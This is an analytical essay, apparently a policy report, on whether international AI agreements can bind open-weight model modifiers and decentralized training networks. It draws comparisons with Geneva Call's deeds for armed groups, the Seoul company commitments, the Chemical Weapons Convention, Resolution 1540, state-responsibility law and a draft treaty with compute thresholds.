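# Decentralized open-source developers and the AI agreements they cannot sign

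## Open models, diffuse developers and the argument that agreements cannot reach them

An AI agreement is a promise between governments, or between companies, to limit how they build, release or use artificial intelligence. Each side needs someone who can sign it and whom the others can hold to account if it is broken. But much of the work on AI models is done by diffuse developers, people who build or modify models without a common organisation that can act for them. People in many countries download models that companies have published, change them and share the results, and a few pool their computers to train new ones. The question is whether agreements can work when these people are not party to them.

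The argument that agreements cannot reach open-source developers is mostly about agreements that do not exist yet. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, surveyed the European Union, the United States, China, Britain and the international forums and found no international consensus on how to govern freely downloadable models. A year later, as the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington, Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wrote that the matter had still received "surprisingly little attention".

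### Weights, training and fine-tuning

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. Moonshot AI published them in July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). They fit on one ordinary hard drive.

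Training sets a model's numerical weights. The developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced it. This is repeated trillions of times. Usually a reinforcement learning stage follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the developer shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Developers also use later stages of training to add safeguards against harmful use, such as a tendency to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack. The usual measure of a training run's scale is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The biggest runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts their power demand at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about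 80,000 households.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from finished weights. It uses far fewer examples than the original training, and the developer pays only for the additional training. Many people reduce the cost further by leaving the original weights unchanged and training an adapter, a small add-on file that alters the model's output. Fine-tuning can still change a model substantially. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that the company made its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by training K3 further. The French company Mistral reports that three weeks of extra reinforcement learning raised its Large 4 model's score from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Both companies have far more computing power than a hobbyist, so these results show what further training can achieve but give little indication of what it costs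 an amateur.

Removing something from a model is generally easier than adding to it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which malicious fine-tuning removed safeguards from open models, and other work in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data weakened them by accident. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, but that figure applies to the version Mistral released, and a fine-tuned copy may behave quite differently.

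### What release gives away

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The strict definition of "open source" requires more, including the training code and information about the data, which fewer and fewer releases supply. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The weights matter most for agreements, because anyone who has them can use and alter the model without learning how its makers built it.

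Once someone downloads a model's weights, the developer loses all the powers of a host over that copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers as monitoring how people use the model, capping their requests, investigating abuse, cutting off customers, improving the safeguards and withdrawing the model. Moonshot held all of them over Kimi K3.1 Pro for about twelve days. On 23 October 2026, customers could reach the model only through Moonshot's own services, and Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that the weights were promised for 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

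Moonshot could delete the files from Hugging Face, but neither company can delete them from other people's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that there is no way to roll back all existing copies, and that a developer who finds a flaw can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision. A licence that forbids certain uses offers limited protection. Özcan and colleagues point to Meta's open models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used even though the licence prohibited military purposes.

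The company, institute or project that first publishes a model's weights still decides what goes into them. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it published K3.1 Pro. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run or fine-tune, which for now concentrates the risk of misuse among people with resources. Releasing the file is therefore irreversible, but it is much less clear that release irreversibly enables large-scale use.

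### Four kinds of actor

Discussions of "the open-source community" tend to group together people and organisations in very different positions. For the purposes of an agreement, they differ in whether they have a principal, meaning a person or body that can make a promise for the group and be held to it.

Agreements can reach companies that release model weights, because each has managers, assets and a home government. Moonshot and Mistral are examples, and Amazon (2026) joined them on 1 December with Ergo, a model it invites customers to run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data.

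A modifier is anyone who changes a released model, usually by fine-tuning it. Some modifiers are companies, but a great many are individuals. One account, alvdansen, which Longpre and colleagues class as an unaffiliated user, received 3.1% of all downloads of models published in the year to August 2025, compared with 4.6% for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Unaffiliated users together accounted for 33.8% and online or international communities for another 23.8%, each more than China (17.1%) or the United States (15.8%). Nobody can sign an agreement on behalf of these people, most of whom are connected only by using the same website.

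Some community projects have a coordinator. INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters, was trained on computers on several continents that exchanged updates over the ordinary internet. The start-up Prime Intellect organised the run. Contributors could come and go, but Prime Intellect was a firm with investors and a bank account, and a government or another company could have negotiated with it.

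The last case is a network designed to run without a central coordinator. In the design Kryś and colleagues describe, a new machine would join without anybody's approval, the other machines would check its contribution using cryptographic proofs, and the machines would synchronise the model directly with one another. If some dropped out, the rest would reorganise and carry on. The closest familiar example is a blockchain such as Ethereum. When they wrote, in mid-2025, no training protocol worked fully this way, though Prime Intellect had named it as a goal and partial prototypes existed.

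Distributed training means training across several sites under one coordinating body. Large companies do this routinely, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. Decentralized training means that many parties contribute the computers and no central body coordinates them. Kryś and colleagues classify INTELLECT-1 as decentralized, but they also say that most existing networks keep some central element, either a server that all the updates pass through or an organisation that assigns the work. An outsider therefore can't tell from the distance between the machines whether there is someone to negotiate with.

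Companies build most of the capable open models of late 2026. The models Hedlin lists as leading, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all come from Chinese firms, and the American and European contenders include Ergo and Mistral Large 4. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which covers a longer period, tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models and names mostly companies as their makers, along with a few research institutes.

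This is consistent with the large download shares of unaffiliated users. Longpre and colleagues counted models of every kind, including image generators and small classifiers, and credited whoever uploaded the file, even if a company had done the expensive training. Lambert and Brand exclude classifiers, arguing that small specialised models can dominate download counts while having little effect on technical progress. Actors without a principal usually build on models from companies that have one. By February 2026, 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations of the models on Lambert and Brand's list started from Qwen. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced how 1.86 million models on Hugging Face were derived from one another and found large family trees, with some fine-tuned models built on other fine-tuned models.

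### What an agreement might restrict

Proposals differ in what they would have governments promise, and diffuse developers threaten some of those promises more than others.

An agreement could limit the scale or capability of new models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers draft treaty text for governments that want to stop anyone, anywhere, from building an AI far beyond human ability. Such rules often rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which they apply. An agreement could also restrict the release of models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists restrictions on open source, along with export controls and security requirements, as possible parts of a deal against the spread of dangerous capabilities. An agreement could instead forbid only particular uses. *Mechanisms to Verify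 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives lethal autonomous weapons as an example.

That last work focuses on parties that sign a treaty and then cheat in secret, so it treats well-resourced states as the main threat. The argument about diffuse developers starts from a different possibility, that an agreement might fail even if every signatory keeps its word, because of the people, groups and states it does not bind.

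### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An agreement restrains only those who consent to it or whom one of its parties controls.
2. Diffuse developers cannot consent as a body.
3. States cannot control diffuse developers well enough.
4. Diffuse developers can build or modify models capable enough to defeat the agreement's purpose.

Therefore, agreements on AI fail.

Premise 1 gives two ways to restrain people, premises 2 and 3 rule them out, and premise 4 is that the people left unrestrained matter. To defend agreements, one has to find a flaw in at least one of the four premises.

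The argument is sound only if "control" means the same thing throughout. If it means giving orders and punishing disobedience, premise 1 requires that nothing else ever restrains an outsider. Moonshot's decision to leave out hacking data counts against that, since it limited what every later modifier received without commanding any of them. If "control" covers anything a party does that narrows what outsiders can do, including through the firms that supply them, premise 1 becomes hard to deny. But premise 3 then becomes a much stronger claim, because it must hold for all those indirect means as well.

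Premise 2 is true only if there is no principal, such as a foundation, project leader or assembly, whose signature would commit the other developers. Pledges of good behaviour from ten thousand individual modifiers would not refute it, because they would not bind the next modifier. The premise fits individual modifiers and a network with no coordinator, but not Moonshot. It fits a project like INTELLECT-1 only if contributors could carry on without the start-up that organised them.

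*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a defence of premise 3, the claim about state control. The critic Mueller says that computing for AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would take total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. The premise holds only if policing individuals fails and pressure on the businesses that developers depend on fails too. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control once they publish. Running an open model at scale takes specialised computing, mostly located in large data centres, which Kryś and colleagues see as one such chokepoint. Files cross borders easily, so weak control in a handful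 of countries might be enough to make the premise true, if people there could also get the chips.

Whether premise 4 is true depends on the agreement, because "capable enough" means different things for different purposes. A single leaked or defiantly released copy may be enough to defeat a ban on releasing dangerous weights, without anyone having to train anything. A ban on a particular use fails if modified models are good enough for that use, even if better ones exist. But to defeat a limit on the most advanced systems, diffuse developers would have to reach that level themselves. danielms (2026), who works at a company that serves open models, argues along these lines in the post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that stopping frontier development does not require a ban on open weights. The post's reasons are that current open models are too weak to begin improving themselves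 and that research on that scale takes enormous computing power. How far open models trail closed ones also matters; Hedlin cites a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber skills.

The premise is only that diffuse developers *can* defeat an agreement's purpose, but the conclusion follows only if some of them do. With enough developers, that may be a small additional assumption if one person can succeed alone, but a much larger one if success takes thousands of people and their machines working together for months.

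In premises 3 and 4, the meaning of "well enough" and "capable enough" also depends on how many violations an agreement can withstand. An agreement that would still achieve its purpose despite a few hundred violations a year needs only moderate policing. If a single violation would be a catastrophe, policing has to be close to perfect, which makes premise 3 far easier to defend.

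## What a group must be able to do to sign an agreement

Premise 2 of the argument is that diffuse developers cannot consent to an agreement as a body. Anyone can put a name on a document, so the premise has to be about what makes a signature worth having. The other side gives something up in return for a promise, and it needs a reason to rely on that promise. A party that others can rely on has four abilities:

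1. Others can identify it. They know who made the promise and can recognise the same party later.
2. It can consent. Somebody has the authority to accept terms on behalf of all the members.
3. It can deliver. When it promises that its members will do something, they mostly do it.
4. It can lose something. If it breaks the promise, the other parties can make it worse off.

A party that others can punish is able to make promises they will believe. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of companies, which have a legal right to be sued as well as to sue. Hardly anyone would ask for the right to be sued, but a company without it would struggle to borrow money, because a lender would have no hold over it if it failed to repay. Developers whom nobody can find or fine are safe from the courts, but they have little to offer in a negotiation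 because nobody can hold them to their promises.

Consent is harder for a group than for a person because members disagree. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit ask when a collection of people counts as an agent in its own right. Roughly, the group needs beliefs, goals and a way of acting on them, and these have to stay coherent as its members argue and vote.

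Majority voting can commit a group to inconsistent positions even when each member's views are consistent. Suppose three people run a model project and vote on whether a new model is dangerous, whether the project should withhold dangerous models, and whether it should withhold this one. Anna votes yes on all three. Ben thinks the model is dangerous but opposes withholding dangerous models, so he votes to release it. Carla supports withholding dangerous models but thinks this one is harmless, so she votes to release it too. The project has then decided, by two votes to one each time, that the model is dangerous, that it will withhold dangerous models, and that it will release this one.

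List and Pettit's solution is a procedure that lets some decisions settle others. The three could vote only on the first two questions and accept whatever follows from the answers, or they could let a chair decide. A group without a leader can therefore consent if its members have accepted a suitable procedure beforehand. An online poll of whoever turns up doesn't qualify, because next month's poll may contradict it and nobody has agreed to treat either as final.

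### How the law of treaties equips states

International law already settles most questions about whether a state can sign an agreement and who can sign for it. Under Article 6 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), every state has the capacity to conclude treaties. Under Article 7, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can represent the state because of their office, while other people generally need a document of authorisation, known as full powers. If someone without authority signs, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

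The convention also sets rules for carrying out a treaty and for what a party can lose by breaking it. A treaty normally binds a state across its whole territory, and a state cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform. If one party commits a serious breach of a treaty among many states, the others can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either with that party alone or for everyone. A single state can also suspend its own performance if the treaty is one in which a party's serious breach "radically changes the position of every party". A treaty limiting the most capable AI systems would probably be of that kind, since each state would hold back on the understanding that its rivals were doing the same.

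A developers' forum can't use any of these procedures, because the convention covers only written agreements between states. The convention does leave room for some other bodies to make binding international agreements. According to the commentary *Article 6. Capacity of States to conclude treaties*, Article 6 is meant to protect states' capacity from attempts to limit it. Article 3 preserves the legal force of agreements between states and "other subjects of international law", a category that includes international organisations. Private companies and groups of hobbyists generally fall outside that category, so they can make contracts and pledges but not treaties.

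Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state, meaning one that is not a party to it, without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the third state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. This rule resembles a legal version of premise 1, but it protects only states, so a programmer living in a country that has signed a treaty cannot invoke it.

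Most AI treaty proposals are written for states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. One, by Miotti and Wasil, is a draft treaty for a worldwide cap on training computation. Its members are "State Parties", which would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. The review itself recommends a treaty that would require audits of developers, overseen by a network of government AI safety institutes with the power to pause development. Under both treaties, governments would agree to rules that regulate developers. The review also covers *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), a scheme for the developers of the most advanced models. Those developers are organisations with managers who could decide to join. Neither the draft treaty nor the pausing scheme makes the people who modify open models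 a party to the agreement.

### Armed groups that sign

Groups other than states can make useful promises, and some of the evidence comes from civil wars. In the late 1990s, campaigners against anti-personnel mines realised that a ban among governments would not get rid of the weapon, because rebels also laid mines and could not join the treaty. Anyone drafting an AI agreement today has much the same problem. The campaigners responded by founding Geneva Call in 2000, a Swiss organisation that persuades armed groups to accept humanitarian rules.

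Geneva Call's main tool is a written pledge, the Deed of Commitment. According to Geneva Call's *Deeds of Commitment*, the group's political and military leaders sign a fixed text, which they must accept in full. Geneva Call countersigns as witness, and the Canton of Geneva also signs and keeps the document. Legally, the deed is a unilateral declaration. It doesn't change the group's legal status, and Geneva Call insists that it doesn't legitimise the group either. This matters to governments, which are reluctant to see rebels treated as equals.

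Geneva Call lists 54 signatories to the deed on mines, 31 to the deed on protecting children, 26 to the one on sexual violence, six to the one on health care and one to the one on starvation. Many groups appear on several lists. Geneva Call's *About us*, which avoids this double counting, reports that by January 2019 the organisation had engaged more than 120 groups and over 60 had signed at least one deed. The work has since spread, mostly through lighter promises. Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records contact with 186 groups and fifteen new written commitments that year, at least eight of which were simpler declarations.

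*Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) gives the most detailed account of whether signatories keep their word. Bongard and Somer both worked for Geneva Call, which checks compliance in three ways. Signatories report on themselves, outsiders such as local charities and journalists supply information, and Geneva Call's staff visit the territory. Groups agree to these visits when they sign, so the staff need no further permission from them. At the time of the count, 41 groups had signed the mine deed. Of these, 38 had reported as required, and the other three had dissolved soon after signing. Staff had visited 29 of the groups, and signatories had destroyed more than 20,000 stockpiled mines.

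One of the investigations allows a direct comparison between a non-state signatory and a state. In 2006 United Nations monitors reported that Ethiopia had sent 180 anti-personnel mines to the authorities in Puntland, a self-governing region of Somalia. Both denied it. Puntland had signed a deed, and in 2007 it let Geneva Call's team inspect weapons stores in several military camps. The team found no sign of the alleged shipment, only 48 old mines that Puntland had already declared. A British charity destroyed those mines the following year. Ethiopia belonged to the Ottawa Convention, the states' treaty against mines, but the other member states never used the treaty's own procedure for sending investigators.

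These figures come from Geneva Call itself and cover only groups that were willing to sign, so they can't show how unwilling groups would have behaved. Governments also kept Geneva Call out of the territory of five signatories, so finding no violations there means less. But some of the results would be hard to fake. According to Geneva Call, Kurdish forces in Syria demobilised 149 child soldiers after signing the deed on children. The Independent reported that a Congolese group had released 35 children over five years of work with Geneva Call. Evidently, leaders' promises can change what a group's members do, even if the group has no seat at the United Nations and cannot join treaties.

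The penalty for breaking a deed is slight. Geneva Call raises the matter with the group in private, asks for a remedy, and can go public if the group refuses. At worst, Geneva Call might repudiate the deed, but it has never done so. The arrangement depends on leaders who care about their reputation, perhaps because they hope to govern one day.

### Why the chain of command matters

Geneva Call lets a group sign a deed only if the group has a clear chain of command that carries orders to every level. Geneva Call's staff must also have direct access to the group's territory. If either condition is not met, talks continue but the group cannot sign.

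In 2002 the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel group in the southern Philippines, admitted to investigators that its fighters had used explosives set off by pulling a string. It believed the deed allowed them. The investigators explained that some of these devices were forbidden because a victim could trigger them by accident, and the Front's leaders agreed to give them up. This worked because the Front had leaders who could negotiate and give orders. Seven years later, investigators returned after new allegations. Bongard and Somer report that the team established that anti-personnel mines had been used in two incidents and thought it probable in a third. With several armed groups active in the area, the team could not prove who was responsible. The Front's leaders could answer for their own fighters, but outsiders had trouble telling which fighters were theirs.

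Geneva Call asks less of groups with weaker command. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, local self-defence movements have spread and fragmented command, so Geneva Call has turned to simplified commitments suited to local conditions. In South Sudan, it has had to adjust its approach because members keep defecting from one group to another.

This limits how far the example applies to software. Armed groups have a chain of command because they need one to fight, and Geneva Call uses that existing structure. Someone fine-tuning a model at home doesn't need a commander. Leaving is also much easier for a developer. A fighter who deserts usually gives up pay and protection, while a developer who leaves an open project can copy all of it and start a fork, an independent version that continues under its own rules. A project leader who gives an unpopular order may therefore lose developers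 to a new competing project.

### What companies promised in Seoul

AI companies have the command structures that many armed groups lack, but their promises have not been clearly stronger. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that other organisations joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts four. Each signatory promised to publish a policy for assessing and managing severe risks. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks stayed above thresholds in that policy. The first sixteen included Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu AI,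 which makes the GLM models, so the pledge covered some companies that release open weights.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, counted twelve companies with published policies, compared with twenty that had signed. Nine months after the Seoul summit, the Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, concluded that the companies had fallen short of their promises. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of them had yet to give the British government's testers that access by late April 2024.

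Everyone knew who the companies in Seoul were, and their executives had the authority to sign and to instruct their staff. But the companies had little to lose by breaking their commitments, which were voluntary and let each company set its own thresholds. The main penalty was bad publicity. Publicity is also Geneva Call's only sanction, but an armed group that signs a deed gives outside inspectors a standing right to visit, and the companies in Seoul gave nobody an equivalent right. A group needs a principal to make a promise, but someone must also check that the group keeps it and penalize the group if it doesn't.

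### Four things a group can lack

Calling open-source development "decentralised" can mean that a group lacks a known identity, a leader, a fixed membership or legal personality. Each of these absences hinders a different ability the group needs to sign an agreement, so the word alone doesn't settle whether anyone can negotiate with the group.

When a developer is anonymous, other parties can't be sure whom they are dealing with. The developer can partly solve this by signing messages with a secret cryptographic key, which proves that the messages all come from the same source without revealing a name. Others can then recognise the developer from one year to the next and build some trust. But they still can't send the developer a fine, or tell whether the same person has opened a second account under another key.

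A group without a leader may have nobody to accept terms, although an agreed voting procedure can take a leader's place. A group also has trouble keeping its promises if its membership isn't fixed. If it promises that its members will not remove safeguards from models, some of them may leave within days, and new members may join who never heard of the promise.

Legal personality means that a group can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A court cannot fine a group without legal personality, though it may still be able to pursue individual members. But an armed group can sign and honour a deed without it, because the group has leaders, members who obey and a reputation to protect.

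The table compares six cases on the four abilities. In a token-governed network, people vote in proportion to the digital tokens they hold, which they can usually buy and sell freely.

| Case | Can others identify it? | Can it consent? | Can it deliver? | Can it lose something? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | Yes, through its directors | Yes, for its staff and services, but not for people who have downloaded its weights | Yes: money, contracts and reputation |
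| Software foundation | Yes | Yes, through its board | For official releases, but not for other people's copies | Yes: funds, trademarks and sponsors |
| Project led by one maintainer | Usually | Yes, for the official version | For the official version, as long as contributors don't leave for a fork | Yes, as an individual: reputation, and sometimes legal liability |
| Token-governed network | The network, yes; its voters, often not | Yes, if its rules make votes binding | For whatever the votes control, such as shared funds or software | Its shared funds, if a court can reach them |
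| Forum of hobbyists | The operator, usually; most members, no | Only the operator, and only for the site | Only for what appears on the site | The operator can lose the site; members lose very little |
| One pseudonymous modifier | As an account, but not as a person | Yes, for one person | Yes, for one person | Only the account and its following |

A company has all four abilities, so premise 2 is false for most of the organisations that build capable open models. The foundation and the maintainer (the person who decides which changes enter a project) can promise less. Either could promise that official releases will carry certain safeguards, because the foundation's rules or the maintainer's decisions determine what goes into those releases, but neither could promise that nobody will remove the safeguards from a copy. The foundation's promise is probably more durable, since a board continues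 when its members leave, while a maintainer can quit.

The token-governed network is the hardest to classify. If its rules make votes binding, it has the kind of procedure List and Pettit ask for, and it can consent without a leader. It could agree to stop paying for a certain kind of training run, and its software might enforce the decision automatically, but it could not make commitments about what its token holders do elsewhere. Its voters also change whenever tokens change hands, so a later majority may reverse the promise. Its lack of legal personality may not protect it from lawsuits, since an American court has treated one such network, Ooki DAO, as an association that a regulator could sue.

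A pseudonymous modifier working alone can agree to terms and carry them out more easily than a committee can. But other people have little reason to rely on the promise, because a modifier who breaks it can abandon the account and start again under another name. The risk of losing a following might keep the owner of a well-known account honest for a while, but once the account is gone, other people have no way to hold the owner to the agreement.

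That leaves two cases in which no one can even make the promise. In the first, the members of a hobbyists' forum, or modifiers as a whole, have nobody who can accept terms for them. A site's operator can agree to take down certain files, but that doesn't bind the people who made them. The second is a training network with no coordinator and no binding vote, if somebody builds one. Premise 2 holds in both cases, and in practice for pseudonymous individuals too.

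Developers could try to escape this position by founding an association with authority over its members. The association would then have a principal. But joining would be voluntary, and the people most likely to remove safeguards from a model would have the least reason to join.

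## How treaties bind people who never signed them

A modifier who belongs to no organisation still lives in a country whose government can make rules for them without their signature. Treaties already reach private people through such rules. If this also works for AI, premise 3 of the argument, that states cannot control diffuse developers well enough, is false, and it matters much less that no one can sign for these developers.

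The method has four steps:

1. States promise one another to forbid something.
2. Each state passes a law that applies to everyone on its territory.
3. Its police, courts and regulators enforce the law.
4. A state that fails to do this answers to the other states.

Many treaties stall at the second step. Without that step, a treaty is "essentially just a declaration of intent", according to the newsletter CBW Events.

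### The Chemical Weapons Convention

A small group with some training can make a chemical weapon, so a ban that covered only governments' arsenals would leave a gap. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids the state itself to do. Each member must back this with criminal penalties, which must also apply to its citizens abroad. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that Article VI also requires members to ensure that toxic chemicals and their ingredients serve only peaceful purposes, which means supervising the companies that handle them.

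Britain applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to individuals through the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which makes producing or using a chemical weapon punishable by up to life imprisonment. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* covers the routine work of declarations, inspections and licences.

Federal prosecutors applied the American statute that implements the convention to a personal dispute. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the door handle and car of a woman who had had an affair with Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb. Bond was charged under the statute and received six years in prison. Her defence was not that she had never agreed to the convention. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not meant the statute to cover a case like this.

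Most members have passed such laws, though many are incomplete. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the convention. Its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) shows that 166 of the 193 members have reported an implementing law. The other 27 have no law or have not reported one. Of the 166, 130 have a law that covers all seven required measures, including penalties and application to citizens abroad. OPCW (2021) counted 118 members with complete laws four years earlier, so the total has grown by about three a year. At that rate, the remaining 63 members would need about two decades.

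These figures come from governments' own reports, and only nine of the 27 members without a reported law answered the latest request for information. They also cover laws, not arrests or inspections.

States have used the fourth step even less. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. No member has ever demanded one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

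### Resolution 1540

A treaty does not reach the residents of a state that stays out of it. The United Nations Security Council can impose obligations on such a state if it belongs to the UN, because the Council's decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every member. In April 2004, the Council used this power to adopt Resolution 1540, which requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate laws" to stop terrorists and other non-state actors who might seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (quoted in the trade publication WorldECR, 2022). Egypt must obey the resolution even though it has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

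The council asked states to report on what they had done. By April 2006, 129 had done so, according to a UN committee report. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) puts the number at 185, with eight still to report.

That is close to complete, but a report may describe measures that a state only plans to take. The 1540 Committee therefore keeps a table of the measures each country actually has in place. Its chair told the council in November 2025 that full implementation "remains a long-term task", 21 years after the vote. The resolution sets no penalty for a state that falls behind. The committee mostly encourages and advises countries and matches those that need help with those that offer it.

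A similar resolution on AI could bind countries that would never sign an AI treaty. But any of the council's five permanent members could veto it, so it would need the support of both the United States and China.

Governments can also enforce weapons laws by watching the firms that sell the ingredients for nerve agent. A law on open models would lack this advantage, because someone who wants to modify a model can download it. The nearest equivalent to a controlled ingredient is the specialised chip, which matters a great deal for large training runs and much less for small changes to an existing model.

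### When a state answers for its residents

If a state passes the laws a treaty requires and a resident breaks them anyway, the law of state responsibility determines whether the state has breached the treaty. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out that law in its Articles on State Responsibility (2001).

A state is responsible for conduct that the law attributes to it. Under Article 4, that includes everything its organs do, such as its ministries, army, police and courts. Under Article 8, it includes what private people do on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Such control is hard to establish. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, held that the United States had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the Contra rebels in Nicaragua committed abuses, even though it had paid,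 trained and armed the rebels. By that standard, a government that gives a grant to an open-source project does not become responsible for everything the volunteers do.

Article 11 covers a state that adopts private conduct as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the court treated the occupation from that point on as an act of Iran. A minister who only praised an illegal model would probably not make its developers' conduct the state's own.

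Outside such cases, the actions of private people are not acts of the state. A programmer who removes a model's safeguards at home does not, by that act alone, put their country in breach of any international obligation.

The country may still be responsible for its own failure to act. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps against serious harm from its territory. Three cases show how the court has developed this duty.

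In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in *Corfu Channel* (1949) it held Albania responsible because Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about them, and it had warned nobody. The court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of other states. It added that controlling a territory does not by itself prove that a state knows what happens there.

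*Pulp Mills* (2010) concerned a paper-pulp factory that a Finnish company had built on the Uruguayan bank of a river shared with Argentina. The court said that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and to exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", which includes monitoring private operators. It added that a state must assess the environmental risks of a project that might seriously harm its neighbour. Uruguay had failed to inform the joint river commission in time, but Argentina could not prove that the factory had caused unlawful pollution, and the factory stayed open.

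The court's climate opinion of July 2025 is the closest of the three to the problem of diffuse developers, because the harm comes from countless private emitters in every country. The court said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction, even when many others contribute to the harm. Compensation is harder to get, because the injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between that failure and its loss. The opinion is advisory, so it binds nobody directly.

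Applied to AI, this reasoning could require a government to have dangerous models assessed before release, monitor the largest training runs, act on credible warnings about a resident or a website, and alert other countries to a serious threat. How much it must do would depend on what it knows, how grave the danger is and what resources it has. It would not have to catch everyone who modifies a model, because due diligence only requires a proper effort.

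It is uncertain whether the duty applies to AI. *Pulp Mills* and the climate opinion concern the environment. *Corfu Channel* is broader, but states disagree about how far it extends to computers. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber operations, but only as a voluntary norm. Britain and Israel have since doubted that there is a binding rule. States have also agreed on few standards for judging a government's efforts. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, concludes that policy has not kept pace with the spread of open models to malicious groups. Governments that want a firm duty on AI will have to write one into a treaty.

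### What the Scher draft would require

The most detailed attempt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI argues that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has most of the same articles and acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

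Both texts follow the pattern of the weapons treaties. Each party promises not to exceed certain limits on training and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them. An entity could be a company, a volunteer project or one person. The limits are:

| Type of training | Amount of computation | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Any | Above 10²² FLOP | The state must report it beforehand |
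| Further training of a finished model, including any model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

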